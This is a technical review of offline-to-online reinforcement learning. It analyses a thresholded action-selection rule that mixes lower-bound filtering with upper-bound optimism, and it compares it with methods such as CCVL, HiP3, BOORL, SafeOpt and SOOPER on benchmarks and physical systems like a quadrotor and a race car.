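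Even if the agent did use the thresholded rule, CCVL differs from CQL in several other ways, including its adaptive δ and a penalty that depends on how often the dataset visits a state. The fine-tuning study leaves out Fixed-CCVL and AEVL, so it can't separate the effects of these differences.

No agent used upper bounds in the offline Asterix tests. On the first 10% of the data, CCVL averaged 7,576 points, compared with 3,906 for CQL and 3,582 for Fixed-CCVL. Its lead over CQL was about 126 on the normalised scale, larger than its lead of 107 after fine-tuning. The adaptive δ could therefore explain most or all of CCVL's best fine-tuning result.

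The study also provides no evidence that the rule makes exploration safer. It reports scores only before and after fine-tuning, so an agent that played badly through most of fine-tuning could have the same results as one that improved steadily. A test of safety would need to measure the reward lost during fine-tuning.

### A test that would isolate the rule

A direct test would be to train both bounds once, then give copies of the same networks to agents that differ only in how they choose actions. One agent would choose the action with the highest lower bound, another the action with the highest upper bound, and the rest would use the thresholded rule with different thresholds. *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the first two methods as separate algorithms that start from the same offline dataset.

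The slack version of the rule would suit this test because varying the slack would cover both extremes and the range between them. A slack of zero gives the pessimistic agent, apart from ties, and a slack larger than the gap between any two lower bounds gives the optimistic one. The slack version would also work in Pong, where the fraction β can leave the agent with no action to choose. All the agents should use the same δ, because a smaller δ has much the same effect as a stricter threshold.

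The researchers could first compare the agents without further training, to measure how the rule affects immediate performance. Each agent would then learn from the data it collected, so that the benefits of exploration could appear. It would also help to record how often the thresholded rule picks an action that neither the pessimist nor the optimist would pick. If this is rare, the threshold mostly switches the agent between the two extremes.

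Such a test would need more runs than the offline study had. If the standard deviation between runs is 30 points, detecting a difference of 20 points with 80% probability takes about 35 runs per agent in each game. Five runs would reliably detect only differences above about 50 points.

### Later work

No later paper appears to have reused or tested equation 9. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (2023) and *Uni-O4* (2023) both cite the CCVL paper, but a citation is not evidence of how well the rule works. More recent work has developed some of the same ideas in other ways.

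Upadhyay's UNIQ method adapts its caution to each state, with more pessimism in states that the dataset covers poorly, whereas CCVL uses the same δ everywhere at a given moment. Upadhyay cites a theoretical result that the ideal margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as in CCVL's count-based update. Adapting to each state could improve the lower bounds that the thresholded rule uses, but it doesn't test whether choosing by upper bounds works.

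*Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) uses offline data to learn upper and lower bounds on the value of each state, then uses these bounds to guide online exploration. The agent always takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which is at most the action's offline upper value plus twice its current uncertainty bonus. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 8 and another action has an offline upper value of 6. Once the second action's bonus falls below 1, its estimate must be below 8, so the agent stops choosing it. As in action elimination, the agent drops actions that can't be the best, but it may still try one with a very low lower bound.

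*Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses both bounds to decide whether to trust a Q-value learned offline. The method assumes that any incorrect offline value is wrong by more than a known amount. If the interval between the current bounds lies close enough to the offline value, the agent can conclude that the value is correct and use it. Otherwise, it explores using the upper bounds.

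For example, suppose the offline value is 8 and the interval must lie between 7.5 and 8.5. Bounds of 7.7 and 8.3 pass, but bounds of 7.7 and 9.0 fail. Unlike the threshold in equation 9, this test checks how accurate the estimate is, so a bad action with accurate bounds can pass and a promising action with inaccurate bounds can fail.

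## Benchmark experiments with other mixtures of optimism and caution

Researchers usually test offline training followed by online learning on simulated robots. The most common benchmark is D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for tasks such as hopping, walking and running. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) describes two typical failures on such tasks. Some agents are too conservative to improve much online, and others suddenly perform much worse.

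The thresholded rule is meant to avoid both failures by limiting optimism instead of removing it. No experiment in this section uses the rule, but several compare optimistic, cautious and mixed agents.

### A pool of policies from optimistic to cautious

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces HiP3, a method that postpones the choice between optimism and caution until the agent is online. HiP3 first trains several neural networks to predict the next state and the reward. It then trains a pool of policies, each with a different balance between high predicted reward and low uncertainty in the predictions.

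In a preliminary experiment, HiP3's developers took one optimistic and one cautious policy from each of four pools before seeing the online task. They fine-tuned each policy separately for 100,000 steps, once on the original task and once on a changed version. The changed version had stronger gravity, 20% more friction, added noise, less reward for moving forward and a higher cost for using the motors. The final scores were:

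| Robot and offline data | Original task, optimistic | Original task, cautious | Changed task, optimistic | Changed task, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random behavior | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| HalfCheetah, early training | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random behavior | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, early training | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

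The cautious policies did better on every original task and the optimistic ones on every changed task, although one of the differences is only 1.5 points. This counts against choosing one β for the thresholded rule in advance, since the best value would depend on how much the task has changed since the data were collected. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that the best degree of optimism also varied between tasks and during learning for agents that learn entirely online, and that an agent that switched between optimism and pessimism did better than methods with a fixed degree.

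CCVL's way of adapting δ might worsen performance on a changed task. If returns are lower than predicted from the data, the corrected version of its update would make the agent more cautious, but HiP3's optimistic policies did better in that situation.

The table supports only tentative conclusions, however. In three of the four cases, the optimistic policy scored higher on the changed task than on the original, even though the changes were meant to make the task harder. A greater willingness to explore doesn't explain this. The results also lack any measure of variation between runs.

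"Optimistic" also means something weaker here than in the thresholded rule. HiP3's optimistic policies mostly ignore uncertainty, whereas an agent that maximises an upper bound favours it. HiP3 measures uncertainty by the largest standard deviation that any of its networks predicts, which can reflect randomness in the outcomes as well as a lack of data.

### How well the pool works

The full method stores up to 100 policies. Before fine-tuning, it runs each once on the new task and keeps the best five. At every step after that, it estimates how much immediate reward each of the five would earn in the current state, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and follows the policy with the highest total. It continues to train only the policy in use.

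HiP3's developers tested it on 12 datasets, again with original and changed tasks. The average scores after 100,000 online steps were:

| Method | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO (learns online from scratch with a model of the environment) | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL (CQL adjusted for fine-tuning) | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| AWAC (advantage weighting) | 59.6 | 44.9 |
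| PEX (adds a new policy to the offline one) | 54.4 | 40.3 |
| CQL | 41.6 | 29.2 |

HiP3 had the highest score on 7 of the 12 original tasks and 9 of the 12 changed ones. On the original tasks, it lost to other methods on all three datasets that included expert behavior, where staying close to the data works well. With the Walker robot, for example, HiP3 scored 79.3 and Cal-QL scored 109.6.

MBPO came second on average without using any offline data, so part of HiP3's lead over the other methods may come from its model of the environment. Comparing HiP3 with a single-policy version gives a better measure of what the pool of policies adds. The single-policy version averaged 64.0 on the 12 changed tasks, compared with 77.3 for the full method, and scored lower on every task.

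However, giving the agent several levels of caution isn't enough. HiP3's developers also trained five policies that each maximised a fixed weighted sum of the two goals, with weights on predicted reward from 0.9 down to 0.1. On four changed tasks, this pool averaged 62.6, compared with 82.1 for HiP3 and 73.7 for the single policy. The fixed weights may not fully explain the pool's low score, because each policy received only a fifth of the offline training and the agent had only those five to choose from.

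The trial runs that select HiP3's five candidates give it an advantage that the table doesn't show. Running 100 policies for up to 500 steps each can take 50,000 steps, which do not count towards the 100,000. But when the developers ranked the policies from the offline data instead, the average on four changed tasks fell only from 82.1 to 78.4.

These two stages resemble the thresholded rule applied to whole policies. The trial runs discard poor candidates, and an upper bound determines which of the rest to use. Keeping five candidates worked best on most of the tasks where the developers varied the number. They suggest that a smaller set lacks variety, while a larger one leaves too little online training for each candidate. This result partly supports filtering before being optimistic, but their explanation concerns training time rather than the danger of bad actions.

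On average, the agent followed its most-used policy for only 42% of the steps in a run. If different states need different degrees of caution, a single β would be a poor fit even within one task. The switching doesn't prove that they do, because the selector uses only immediate reward and can choose a policy that earns a little more now but leads to worse states.

HiP3 also loses performance at the start of fine-tuning, which its final scores don't show. In 24 runs, the median agent needed 12,000 steps to return to its initial performance, and the slowest needed 38,000. On four original tasks, HiP3's average drop was 7.9, compared with 3.4 for Cal-QL. HiP3's developers suggest keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period.

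### Changing only how the agent picks actions

The thresholded rule changes how an agent acts but not its learned estimates. *Fine-Tuning Offline Policies with Optimistic Action Selection* (Mark, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method of this kind. Keeping the cautious training objective during fine-tuning makes the agent avoid new actions, but replacing it suddenly can destroy what the agent has learned. The agent in this method therefore keeps the same objective throughout, and explores by choosing actions with higher estimated Q-values than those its policy would normally pick.

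Mark and colleagues report that their agent achieved 56% more return on average than alternative methods on movement, navigation and manipulation tasks. This is encouraging for adding optimism only when the agent acts. However, their agent has no lower-bound filter, and it is optimistic by trusting high estimates rather than by adding a bonus for uncertainty. The percentage, like the effect of β, depends on the zero point of the rewards.

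A designer could go further and use the optimistic policy only to collect data, then train a separate cautious policy on all of it. The choice of β would then affect the losses during exploration and the variety of the data, but the agent would not follow the thresholded rule after training.

Variety matters most when the online budget is small. *Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution* (2023) treats fine-tuning mainly as an exploration problem, in which the agent must choose carefully which states and actions to sample. It contrasts this with earlier work that focused on correcting the bias left by offline constraints. A strict filter could waste a small budget on actions that the dataset already covers well.

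*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses optimism to decide which of several policies to train further. It forecasts each policy's future value from its recent progress and selects the policy with the highest upper bound. Suppose one policy has a forecast of 60 ± 5 and another has 50 ± 20. The method trains the second because its upper bound is 70, compared with 65 for the first. A filter with β = 0.9 would reject the second policy because it would require a lower bound of 49.5, and the policy's lower bound is 30. Rejecting it may be sensible if the policy is about to control a robot, but not if the aim is to find out how far it can improve.

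### Sampling from beliefs instead of using bounds

*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* argues against both optimism and pessimism. Its agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it chooses each action with a probability equal to its belief that the action is best.

In the four-action example, suppose the agent's beliefs about each action follow a normal distribution around the observed average, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the interval's width. Thompson sampling would then take A about 37% of the time, B 35%, C 27% and D almost never. The thresholded rule with β = 0.9 always takes B. Thompson sampling therefore explores C much more, but each try of C is expected to yield 1.25 less than A.

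The paper's main theorem limits the regret of this agent over T online steps after training on N offline samples. For problems where values are a weighted sum of d features and episodes last H steps, the regret is at most

$$c\sqrt{d^3H^3\iota}\left(\sqrt{\frac{N}{C}+T}-\sqrt{\frac{N}{C}}\right)$$

Here c is a constant, ι is a logarithmic factor, and C is larger when the data cover the best policies poorly. If N/C is 10,000, the expression in brackets is about 0.5 for the first 100 steps, compared with 10 without offline data. Over long horizons it grows only as the square root of T. The theorem therefore guarantees small losses at first and continued learning later.

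This is consistent with the results in which optimism and pessimism tie in the worst case, because the theorem averages over the problems that the agent's beliefs allow. The paper accepts that no such solution exists for the worst case. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are.

Two simple bandit problems in the proofs show where the extremes fail, and the thresholded rule avoids only one of the failures:

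- One action pays 2. Another is equally likely to pay 2.1 or 0, and the dataset contains a single sample of it that paid 2.1. An optimist takes the second action, whose true average is only 1.05. The thresholded rule excludes it if the interval for one sample is wide enough.
- One action pays 1. Another is equally likely to pay 4 or 0, and its only sample paid 0. A pessimist never tries it again, although its true average is 2. The thresholded rule never does either, because the action's lower bound is below zero.

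The paper also tested the idea on a bandit problem with ten actions, 1,000 offline samples spread evenly among them, and 100,000 online rounds. Optimism lost a lot of reward early, and pessimism kept losing reward throughout. Thompson sampling did about as well as pessimism at first and as optimism later. Agents that moved from pessimism to optimism on a fixed schedule did badly, whether they switched gradually or all at once. These agents did not include OTO, which switches according to a budget. Because the offline samples are spread evenly, no action is missing from the data, which makes the problem easy for a lower-bound filter.

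### Belief sampling on simulated robots

For larger problems, the paper's BOORL method approximates the agent's beliefs with an ensemble of five policies, each with its own Q-network. Each pair is trained with a cautious objective on a different random 90% of the data. Online, each policy proposes an action and its Q-network scores it. The agent picks one of these actions with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

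The probabilities depend on the unit of reward, so this isn't quite sampling from beliefs. If two proposals score 8.75 and 8.00, the agent takes the first 68% of the time. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the agent takes the first more than 99.9% of the time, although its uncertainty relative to the rewards is the same.

BOORL nevertheless improved by an average of 33 points across 21 D4RL datasets over 200,000 online steps, compared with 19 for Cal-QL and 16 for PEX. Its lead over RLPD, which skips offline training and adds the offline data to its online training, was much smaller. BOORL's final scores averaged 99 and RLPD's 93.

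In a further test, removing the ensemble and the sampling, while still training on a mixture of old and new data, lowered the final score on all nine datasets, by about 20 points on average. One Walker dataset accounts for 78 of the 178 points lost. BOORL's developers did not test the same ensemble in an agent that chooses by upper bounds, lower bounds or a mixture of the two. The experiments therefore show that an ensemble with random choice works well in fine-tuning, but not that random choice is better than the thresholded rule.

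The early drop in performance also depended on how the agent was trained. Reducing the share of offline data in each training batch from 50% to 15% increased the drop from 4.9 to 20.8 points on one Hopper dataset and from 21.2 to 40.1 on a Walker dataset. Updating the value network less often made the drop smaller, and on another Hopper dataset removed it. A filter on actions can't prevent these losses, because its lower bounds come from the same unstable training.

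### How much the extraction method matters

The thresholded rule is only worth testing if the choice of extraction method makes a real difference. The experiments by Park and colleagues are the best evidence that it does. They ran 15,488 training runs in eight simulated environments, and tuned the strength of each extraction method separately for each setting. Some of the average scores were:

| Task | Value learning | Weighted imitation | Direct adjustment | Candidate sampling |
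|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walking, exploratory data | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Large maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen tasks | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Robot arm, from images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates optimal values without evaluating unrecorded actions, while SARSA estimates the values of the behaviour policy. On the walking task, switching between IQL and SARSA changed the score by at most 15 points, while switching the extraction method changed it by up to 99.

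Park and colleagues think direct adjustment usually performs better partly because it can move slightly beyond the recorded actions. Weighted imitation stays within the range of those actions, and a few samples with very high weights can dominate its training. Going slightly beyond the data therefore seems to help, which fits the rule's premise, but the results don't show whether a second value estimate would add anything.

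They also found that as agents continued to learn online, their policies often became more accurate on the states they visited but not on states like those in the dataset. Unfamiliar states seem to be the main difficulty, and no way of choosing among actions can fully solve it. In such a state the bounds of every action may be unreliable, and the thresholded rule would then be comparing poor estimates.

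In more recent experiments by Lin and colleagues, candidate sampling with IQL's value estimates achieved an average success rate of 68.5% on 30 goal-reaching tasks, compared with 47.9% for the usual method of training the policy on those estimates. Plain Q-learning, which has no built-in caution, also worked well and did better than IQL in most environments. If every candidate resembles the data, the value estimates may need less pessimism, and a lower-bound filter may have fewer candidates to remove.

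Lin and colleagues also varied the strength of CQL's penalty on a task with two cubes. The policy took the fewest unfamiliar actions at a strength of 2 but succeeded most often at 10, and success fell at higher strengths. They suspect that a very strong penalty pushes all the values together, so the network no longer separates good actions from bad ones. That would also weaken the thresholded rule. If the lower bounds of three actions were 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6, all three would pass with β = 0.9, however much their true values differed.

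### Filtering actions that vary continuously

Candidate sampling offers a simple way to apply the slack version of the thresholded rule to continuous actions, such as a robot's motor commands:

1. A policy that imitates the dataset proposes N actions.
2. The agent computes a lower and an upper bound for each.
3. It discards every action whose lower bound is more than ε below the best in the group.
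4. It takes the remaining action with the highest upper bound.

No published benchmark appears to have tested this version of the rule. Park et al. and Lin et al. rank the candidates by a single estimate, as does *Value Flows* (2025) in its offline experiments.

The number of candidates would matter a great deal. In the four-action example, the agent can choose B only if B is among the candidates, and the probability of that is 41% with five draws, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty.

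Drawing more candidates also increases the effect of errors. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the errors in their lower bounds are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest lower bound will be about 1.5 too high with 10 candidates and 2.5 too high with 100. The threshold rises with it, so the agent discards actions that are just as good as the ones it keeps. The highest upper bound is too high for the same reason. Lin and colleagues mention the same risk for a single estimate, since more candidates give the agent more chances to pick an action whose value its network overestimates.

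A fixed imitating policy also limits exploration, because it rarely proposes actions that the behaviour policy wouldn't have taken. *Value Flows* uses candidate sampling offline but switches to a directly trained policy for online fine-tuning. According to the paper, this lets the designer adjust how closely the agent keeps to the data, which helps against excessive pessimism.

Another approach is to follow the slope of the estimates. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) does this for large robot policies that output several actions at a time, because computing the probabilities that weighted imitation needs is difficult for such policies. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to a lower bound. They move the current policy's action μ a fixed distance in the direction g in which the lower bound rises fastest:

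$$\mu_p = \mu + \sqrt{2\sigma}\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where σ limits the size of the move. They use the resulting action for training and not for exploration. For the thresholded rule, an agent could start from this cautious action, then move in the direction that raises the upper bound and stop before the lower bound falls by more than ε. It would need no candidates, but it would only search near its current action and could miss a better one further away.

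## Trials on physical systems with a separate safety limit

Researchers who let a learning agent control a real machine have to avoid damage in every trial. Several of their methods resemble the thresholded rule, because the agent explores only among options that have passed a cautious test. However, the test uses a fixed limit, such as a minimum performance or a maximum level of collision damage, while the thresholded rule's requirement changes with the best lower bound in the current state.

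### Limits on reward and limits on harm

A designer can set the limit on the reward itself or on a separate quantity. To compare the two, suppose that each action in the four-action example also has an estimated collision risk. The cautious estimate of a harmful quantity is its upper bound:

| Action | Bounds on reward | Upper bound on collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.00 to 9.50 | 4% |
| B | 7.45 to 9.95 | 12% |
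| C | 2.50 to 12.50 | 3% |
| D | 5.00 to 6.00 | 1% |

With a minimum reward of 7.2, an optimistic agent can choose A or B, and it takes B, as it does under the thresholded rule with β = 0.9. With a maximum collision risk of 5%, it can choose A, C or D, and it takes C, which might earn little reward but is unlikely to cause a collision. Only A meets both limits.

A fixed minimum and a fraction of the best lower bound also react differently to new data. If more samples raise A's lower bound from 8.0 to 8.4, the thresholded rule's requirement rises from 7.2 to 7.56. B then stops qualifying, although the agent has learned nothing new about B. Under a fixed minimum of 7.2, B still qualifies. But a fixed minimum can exclude every action in a state, so methods that use one need a safe option to start from. (Conservative bandits, by contrast, limit the total loss relative to a baseline.)

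### How SafeOpt extends a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems where each trial tests one setting, such as a pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal injury. Every setting SafeOpt tries must have a true value of at least h, the safety limit. The designer supplies at least one setting that already meets this limit.

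SafeOpt estimates the value of every setting with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values and their uncertainty from trials of similar settings. It also uses a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the value can change per unit of distance between settings. A setting x′ joins the certified safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

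where ℓ(x) is the lower bound at x and d is the distance between the two settings.

For example, suppose the limit is 6, L is 10, and a setting of 0.5 has a lower bound of 7. Every setting within (7 − 6)/10 = 0.1 of it must have a value of at least 6, so SafeOpt certifies the range from 0.4 to 0.6. If a trial at 0.6 then gives a lower bound of 6.8, the range extends to 0.68.

SafeOpt considers two groups of certified settings for the next trial. Potential maximisers have an upper bound at least as high as the highest lower bound, which is the test used in action elimination. Potential expanders are settings whose upper bound, if it were the true value, would certify at least one new setting. The algorithm tries the setting with the widest interval across both groups. When the trials end, it recommends the setting with the highest lower bound.

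Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every SafeOpt trial meets the limit and the algorithm eventually finds a setting whose value is within a chosen distance ε of the best safely reachable value. A setting is safely reachable only if the algorithm can certify it step by step from the starting point. If a region of unsafe settings separates the starting point from a much better setting, SafeOpt may never reach the better setting.

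### Taking the highest upper bound in the safe set

Sui and colleagues also tested SAFE-UCB, a simpler method that certifies settings in the same way but always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. This is the closest counterpart to how the thresholded rule chooses.

SAFE-UCB's simpler rule can stop the safe set from growing. Suppose that the best certified setting has a value of 8, and a setting at the edge of the set has lower and upper bounds of 6.0 and 7.5. SAFE-UCB would not try the edge setting, because the setting's upper bound is below 8. SafeOpt might try it, because a value of 7.5 would certify settings up to 0.15 further out. If a setting with a value of 12 lies in that direction, only SafeOpt is likely to find it.

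In simulations with 100 random functions on a grid of 2,500 settings, SafeOpt had lower average regret after 100 trials than SAFE-UCB, which in some cases failed to try settings just above the limit and stayed at a local optimum. The difference was smaller on recorded data. When the algorithms recommended films to people whose ratings were on file, SafeOpt reached only slightly more films. On data from spinal stimulation in rats, the two methods obtained very similar average muscle responses. An optimistic algorithm without a safety constraint soon broke the limit on both datasets.

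An agent following the thresholded rule could get stuck for the same reason, since it never tries an action just to learn whether others are acceptable. The set of actions the rule admits can also shrink as the agent learns, unlike SAFE-UCB's safe set.

### Tuning a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small four-rotor drone. The algorithm set two gains, which determined how strongly the drone responded to its position error and its speed. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways. Its score depended on how far it was from the target, how much it moved and tilted, and how much control effort it used.

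Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the limit to this score. They reasoned that an unstable controller would score badly over a long enough trial, so a minimum score should also keep the drone stable. They set the limit slightly below the starting controller's performance. A limit equal to that performance would have made it impossible to certify nearby settings, much as β = 1 leaves the thresholded rule with only one action.

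The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of gains, including some that were certain to make the drone crash. It ran 30 trials without testing any that performed below the safety limit, and found gains that gave a fast, smooth response. The first few trials stayed close to the starting gains, later ones spread out to extend the safe set, and the last ones were close to the best gains. An ordinary optimistic algorithm would have started with a combination that makes the drone unstable.

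The drone experiment shows that a lower-bound filter can work on a real machine, but it involved only two gains and one reported sequence of 30 trials, so it gives little evidence about how often the method fails. The drone also started each trial from the same kind of situation, whereas an agent that uses the thresholded rule chooses an action at every step, and one choice can lead to a state where all the remaining actions are bad.

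### Limits on a separate quantity

Berkenkamp and colleagues refer readers to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) for limits that don't depend on performance, such as limits on the controls or on the drone's state. That version of SafeOpt learns a separate function for each constraint, and a setting must satisfy every constraint. In *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, the agent chooses actions by their upper bounds and must satisfy a separate constraint in every round.

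In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) certify a state only if the agent can reach it from the safe set and later return, because a safe state is of little use if the agent can't leave it safely. Their agent first explores the edge of the safe set, then plans with upper bounds on reward, but only through certified states. On simulated grids and recorded terrain data from Mars, it found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, with no safety violations. The agent knew in advance where each action would lead, which is seldom true of a real rover.

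Some methods with a separate limit are not cautious about it during exploration. The agent in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses a low estimate of cost. If an action's cost could be anywhere from 2 to 12 and the limit is 10, the optimistic estimate of 2 is within the limit, while a cautious estimate of 12 exceeds it. The agent can discover that an uncertain action is harmless, but it may exceed the limit in the process.

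### Optimism with a cautious fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, a more recent method for agents that choose an action at every step. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on a fixed dataset. A second, optimistic policy explores, and the cautious one takes over when the risk is too high.

The risk is the expected total of a separate cost, such as damage from collisions, which must stay within a budget d. Before each action, the agent calculates

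$$\Phi = c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, and $Q_c$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If Φ is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the cautious policy's action.

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and $\gamma^t$ is 0.8. An action with an estimated future cost of 5 gives Φ = 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 8, so the agent may take it. An action with an estimated future cost of 8 gives Φ = 10.4, which is over the budget, so the cautious policy takes over.

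This estimate assumes that the cautious policy takes over afterwards, which the agent can always ensure, whereas the thresholded rule's lower bounds rely on optimal play. The budget therefore covers the whole episode, so losses that look acceptable individually can't add up unnoticed.

The optimistic policy trains in a learned model of the environment, with a bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions. In this model, an episode ends whenever the real agent would switch to the cautious policy, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid switching when it can safely earn more. In simulations without these early endings, the agent repeatedly incurred high costs.

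Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the total reward lost while learning. Under suitable conditions, this bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proofs assume a safe starting policy, a model whose uncertainty intervals contain the true dynamics, and a known limit on how complex those dynamics are.

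### Trials with a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. Touching a tire added a cost proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed of a collision quadrupled the cost. Leaving the arena also added to the cost.

In five repetitions with different random seeds, the cautious policy came from a simulator. SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and stayed within the cost budget throughout learning. In another five repetitions, the cautious policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, about ten minutes of data, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the budget. Of all these trials, this second set is the closest to the setting of the thresholded rule, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and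 then continues learning online.

The trials don't show how much the fallback contributed, because Wendl and colleagues don't report training a car without it. The simulations provide that comparison. On five tasks where the dynamics differed from those in training, SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget every time. When another method also stayed within the budget, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. The budget limits the average cost, so a single run could still end in a bad collision.

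Wendl and colleagues studied the effect of pessimism in a simulation, rather than on the car. The agent had to swing up a pole attached to a cart, and they varied how much uncertainty added to its cost estimate. More pessimism made the agent meet the constraint more consistently with little loss of performance, though it earned more reward with less pessimism. They also varied the exploration bonus, and an intermediate value gave the lowest regret. The agent failed to discover safe and rewarding behaviour when the bonus was too small, and wasted time exploring when it was too large.

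### Bounds without a guarantee

The proofs for SafeOpt and SOOPER require bounds that hold with the stated probability. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that this condition usually fails in practice. A Gaussian process gives a mean and a standard deviation for each setting, and the bounds lie some number of standard deviations above and below the mean. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants chose this number by rule of thumb, typically 2, 3 or 4. The safety proof does not apply when the number is chosen this way. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for the quadrotor.

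The reason is the size of the multiplier in SafeOpt's original theory, which is at least the square root of $300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$, where $\gamma_t$ here measures how much the trials can reveal about the function. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, the multiplier would be at least 211 standard deviations for the tenth trial at δ = 0.05. With intervals that wide, the algorithm would hardly ever certify anything.

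Fiedler and colleagues measured what the rule of thumb costs. They generated 100 random functions and drew 10,000 datasets from each. With a multiplier of 2, the true function left the interval somewhere in 27% of the datasets on average. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run:

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
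|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, complexity set to 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, complexity set to 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Valid formula, complexity set to 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

Performance here is the share of the distance between the safety limit and the function's maximum that the recommended setting achieves.

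The average violation rate of 3.95% is consistent with the quadrotor's lack of violations. At that rate, about 96 of every 100 runs would have no violation, so one safe sequence of trials can't establish that a multiplier of 2 is reliable.

The "valid formula" in the table belongs to Real-β-SafeOpt, the first remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It uses a newer and much tighter formula for the multiplier, but the designer must supply an upper limit on the function's complexity, measured by its RKHS norm. The multiplier is always at least as large as this limit. The test functions had a norm of 10, so a valid interval needed at least 10 standard deviations on either side, five times the usual choice.

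Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to work out such a limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. Violations return if the designer sets the limit too low, and the algorithm often can't take its first step if it is too high. SOOPER's proofs also assume a known limit of this kind.

### Separating safety from exploration

The other remedy, LoSBO, stops using the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It certifies a setting x′ near an earlier trial x if

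$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

where y is the measured result of that trial and E is the largest possible measurement error. With a measured value of 7.2, an error of at most 0.2, L = 10 and a limit of 6, every setting within 0.1 is safe. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process still decides which certified setting to try next, so an error in its intervals can waste trials but can't cause a violation.

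*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. The designer can't simply estimate L by testing the machine, because those tests would already have to be safe. In the experiments, LoSBO used a value of L calculated from the true function and increased by 10%. Its perfect safety record therefore only shows what happens when L is right, and an engineer with a poor estimate could still cause violations. There is also no proof that LoSBO eventually explores the whole reachable set.

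A variant called LoS-GP-UCB picks the point with the highest upper bound in LoSBO's safe set, much as SAFE-UCB does in SafeOpt's. It performed very well on a range of simulated problems. This suggests that the tendency to get stuck is often tolerable in practice, which is encouraging for how the thresholded rule chooses.

### What this means for neural networks

Bounds from neural networks have a weaker basis than those from Gaussian processes. For a Gaussian process, a formula gives a valid number of standard deviations to subtract when its assumptions hold. An ensemble of networks has no such formula, so the number is again chosen by rule of thumb. The spread of the networks' predictions can also be far too small, as it was for the four-legged robot.

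SOOPER's proofs also use intervals that contain the true dynamics, while its race car trials estimated uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice, and the car's results support this, but the proofs' guarantee doesn't apply to the trials. CCVL's lower bounds likewise aren't guaranteed to hold when they come from a network, so the thresholded rule may admit actions that valid bounds would exclude.

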